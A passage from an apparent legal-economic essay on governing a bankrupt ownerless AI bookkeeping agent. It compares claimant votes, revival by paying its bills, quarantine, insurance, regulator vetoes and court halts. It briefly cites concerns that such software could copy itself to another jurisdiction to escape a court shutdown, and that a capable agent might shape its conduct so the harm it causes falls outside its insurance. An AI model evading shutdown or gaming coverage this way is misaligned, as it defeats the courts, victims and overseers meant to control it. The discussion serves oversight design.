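| Lender | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Customers | $16,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Host | $5,333 | $9,333 | $6,667 | $1,333 |
| Data supplier | $8,000 | $14,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Injured stranger | $10,667 | $18,667 | $13,333 | $2,667 |
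| Later victims, who lose $60,000 | No loss | $0 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The lender would vote to stop, but only because waiting puts its $50,000 at risk, and it may have no vote because it is sure of full payment. The host and the data supplier would vote to continue, since they would recover more of their old bills and sell the agent another year of computing and data. The customers would gain $120 each and get their books finished. The injured stranger knows the most about the agent's errors, but would receive $8,000 more if the agent continued and the later victims missed the deadline. Even if the stranger voted to stop the agent on principle, the stranger holds only 26.7% of the claims by value, less than the third needed to block a plan.

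Letting later victims share equally doesn't solve the problem. The present creditors would still recover 33% if the agent continued, compared with 27% if it stopped, because the victims would bear most of their own losses. On these figures, the present creditors would prefer to continue unless the expected harm exceeded $112,500, almost four times the $30,000 the agent would earn. If later victims were paid first, the present creditors would want to stop whenever the expected harm exceeded $30,000.

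Priority only helps victims who come forward while there is still money. Bookkeeping errors can take years to surface, so a court would have to hold back about $60,000 in this case, and current creditors would have to wait for it.

LoPucki's main fear is an entity that no human controls. Almost any human would refuse to do some things, and the police can threaten a human with prison. LoPucki thinks software would lack both limits and could copy itself into another jurisdiction if a court closed it down. Bayern had seen few dangers in such entities, because software can already do the same things with one willing human collaborator.

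Giving claimants control would put humans back in charge, which partly answers LoPucki. But 100 customers who each stand to gain $120 might never learn about a bookkeeping service's errors, and they would not face the threat of prison for voting to keep it open.

### Restarting an agent that has stopped

Claimants may not be able to shut an agent down permanently either, because anyone can revive a bankrupt agent on a blockchain by paying its bills. If the bookkeeping agent cost $1,000 a week to run, a customer with an urgent tax return could pay to restart it for a week, even if every other claimant had voted to close it. A fraudster who found the agent useful could do the same.

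Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents with feral cats, which kill at least 1.3 billion birds a year in the United States. The cats are behaving normally, and nobody is held responsible for the damage. Hu and Fangting suggest that authorities who can't destroy a harmful agent could quarantine it instead, for example by getting websites to remove it from their listings and token issuers to freeze its money. They also expect some agents to attract defenders, as wild horses have.

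The law could also make anyone who knowingly restarts a stopped agent liable for the harm it does while running on their money. The customer with the tax return would then hesitate, and a victim would have somebody to sue. Liability would not deter an anonymous payer, so the builder would also need to include a command that permanently retires the agent's key, although whoever could issue that command could also destroy a healthy business.

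### Who could speak for people with no claim

A court could appoint a public representative for the people whom the agent might injure, much as an ombudsman speaks for patients in a failing hospital. The representative could check a sample of the agent's accounts and ask a judge to stop the agent. Fifty hours of this work at $200 an hour would cost $10,000, a quarter of the money available to the unsecured creditors. One office that covered hundreds of agents would be cheaper per case, and an industry levy could pay for it. The representative would still have to predict harm to people nobody had identified, and would have no financial stake in predicting it well.

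An insurer would have money at stake. If the law barred the agent from trading without insurance for strangers it might injure, a fair premium for the coming year would be at least $60,000. The agent would earn only $30,000, so it would have to stop trading without a vote. Compulsory insurance is therefore the most attractive answer where insurers can estimate the risk. But few insurers would have useful data on ownerless agents, and some would refuse to cover safe ones. Pearson also warns that a capable agent might arrange its conduct so that the harm it caused fell outside the policy.

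A regulator could instead have a veto over keeping the agent running. It could act before anyone was hurt, without having to persuade any creditor. But it would need staff who understood the agent's work, and it might be slow to act or have no authority over a host abroad. Stopping this agent would also leave 100 customers without a bookkeeper. Officials tend to be blamed more for accidents they allow than for useful services they close, so they would probably stop some agents that should have continued.

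The cheapest safeguard is to limit claimants to objecting and, on a few matters, vetoing. No claimant could then order the agent to skip a check to earn more. A neutral person would still have to run the agent, and their fee would come out of the same $90,000. A customer should be able to veto the sale of their own records, but if each of the 103 unsecured creditors could veto a sale of the business, any of them could demand payment for agreeing, as the blackmailer did at Indexed Finance.

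No claimant should be able to veto a decision to stop. Any claimant or injured person could ask a judge to halt the agent, and the agent would need the judge's permission to restart. This rule would protect strangers better than any vote among the five claimants, but the rival bookkeeping firm could abuse it by buying a single claim and inventing a complaint. The judge could require anyone requesting a halt to deposit, say, $500, and keep the money if the complaint proved dishonest. But many honest customers with $600 at stake would be unwilling to risk that much.
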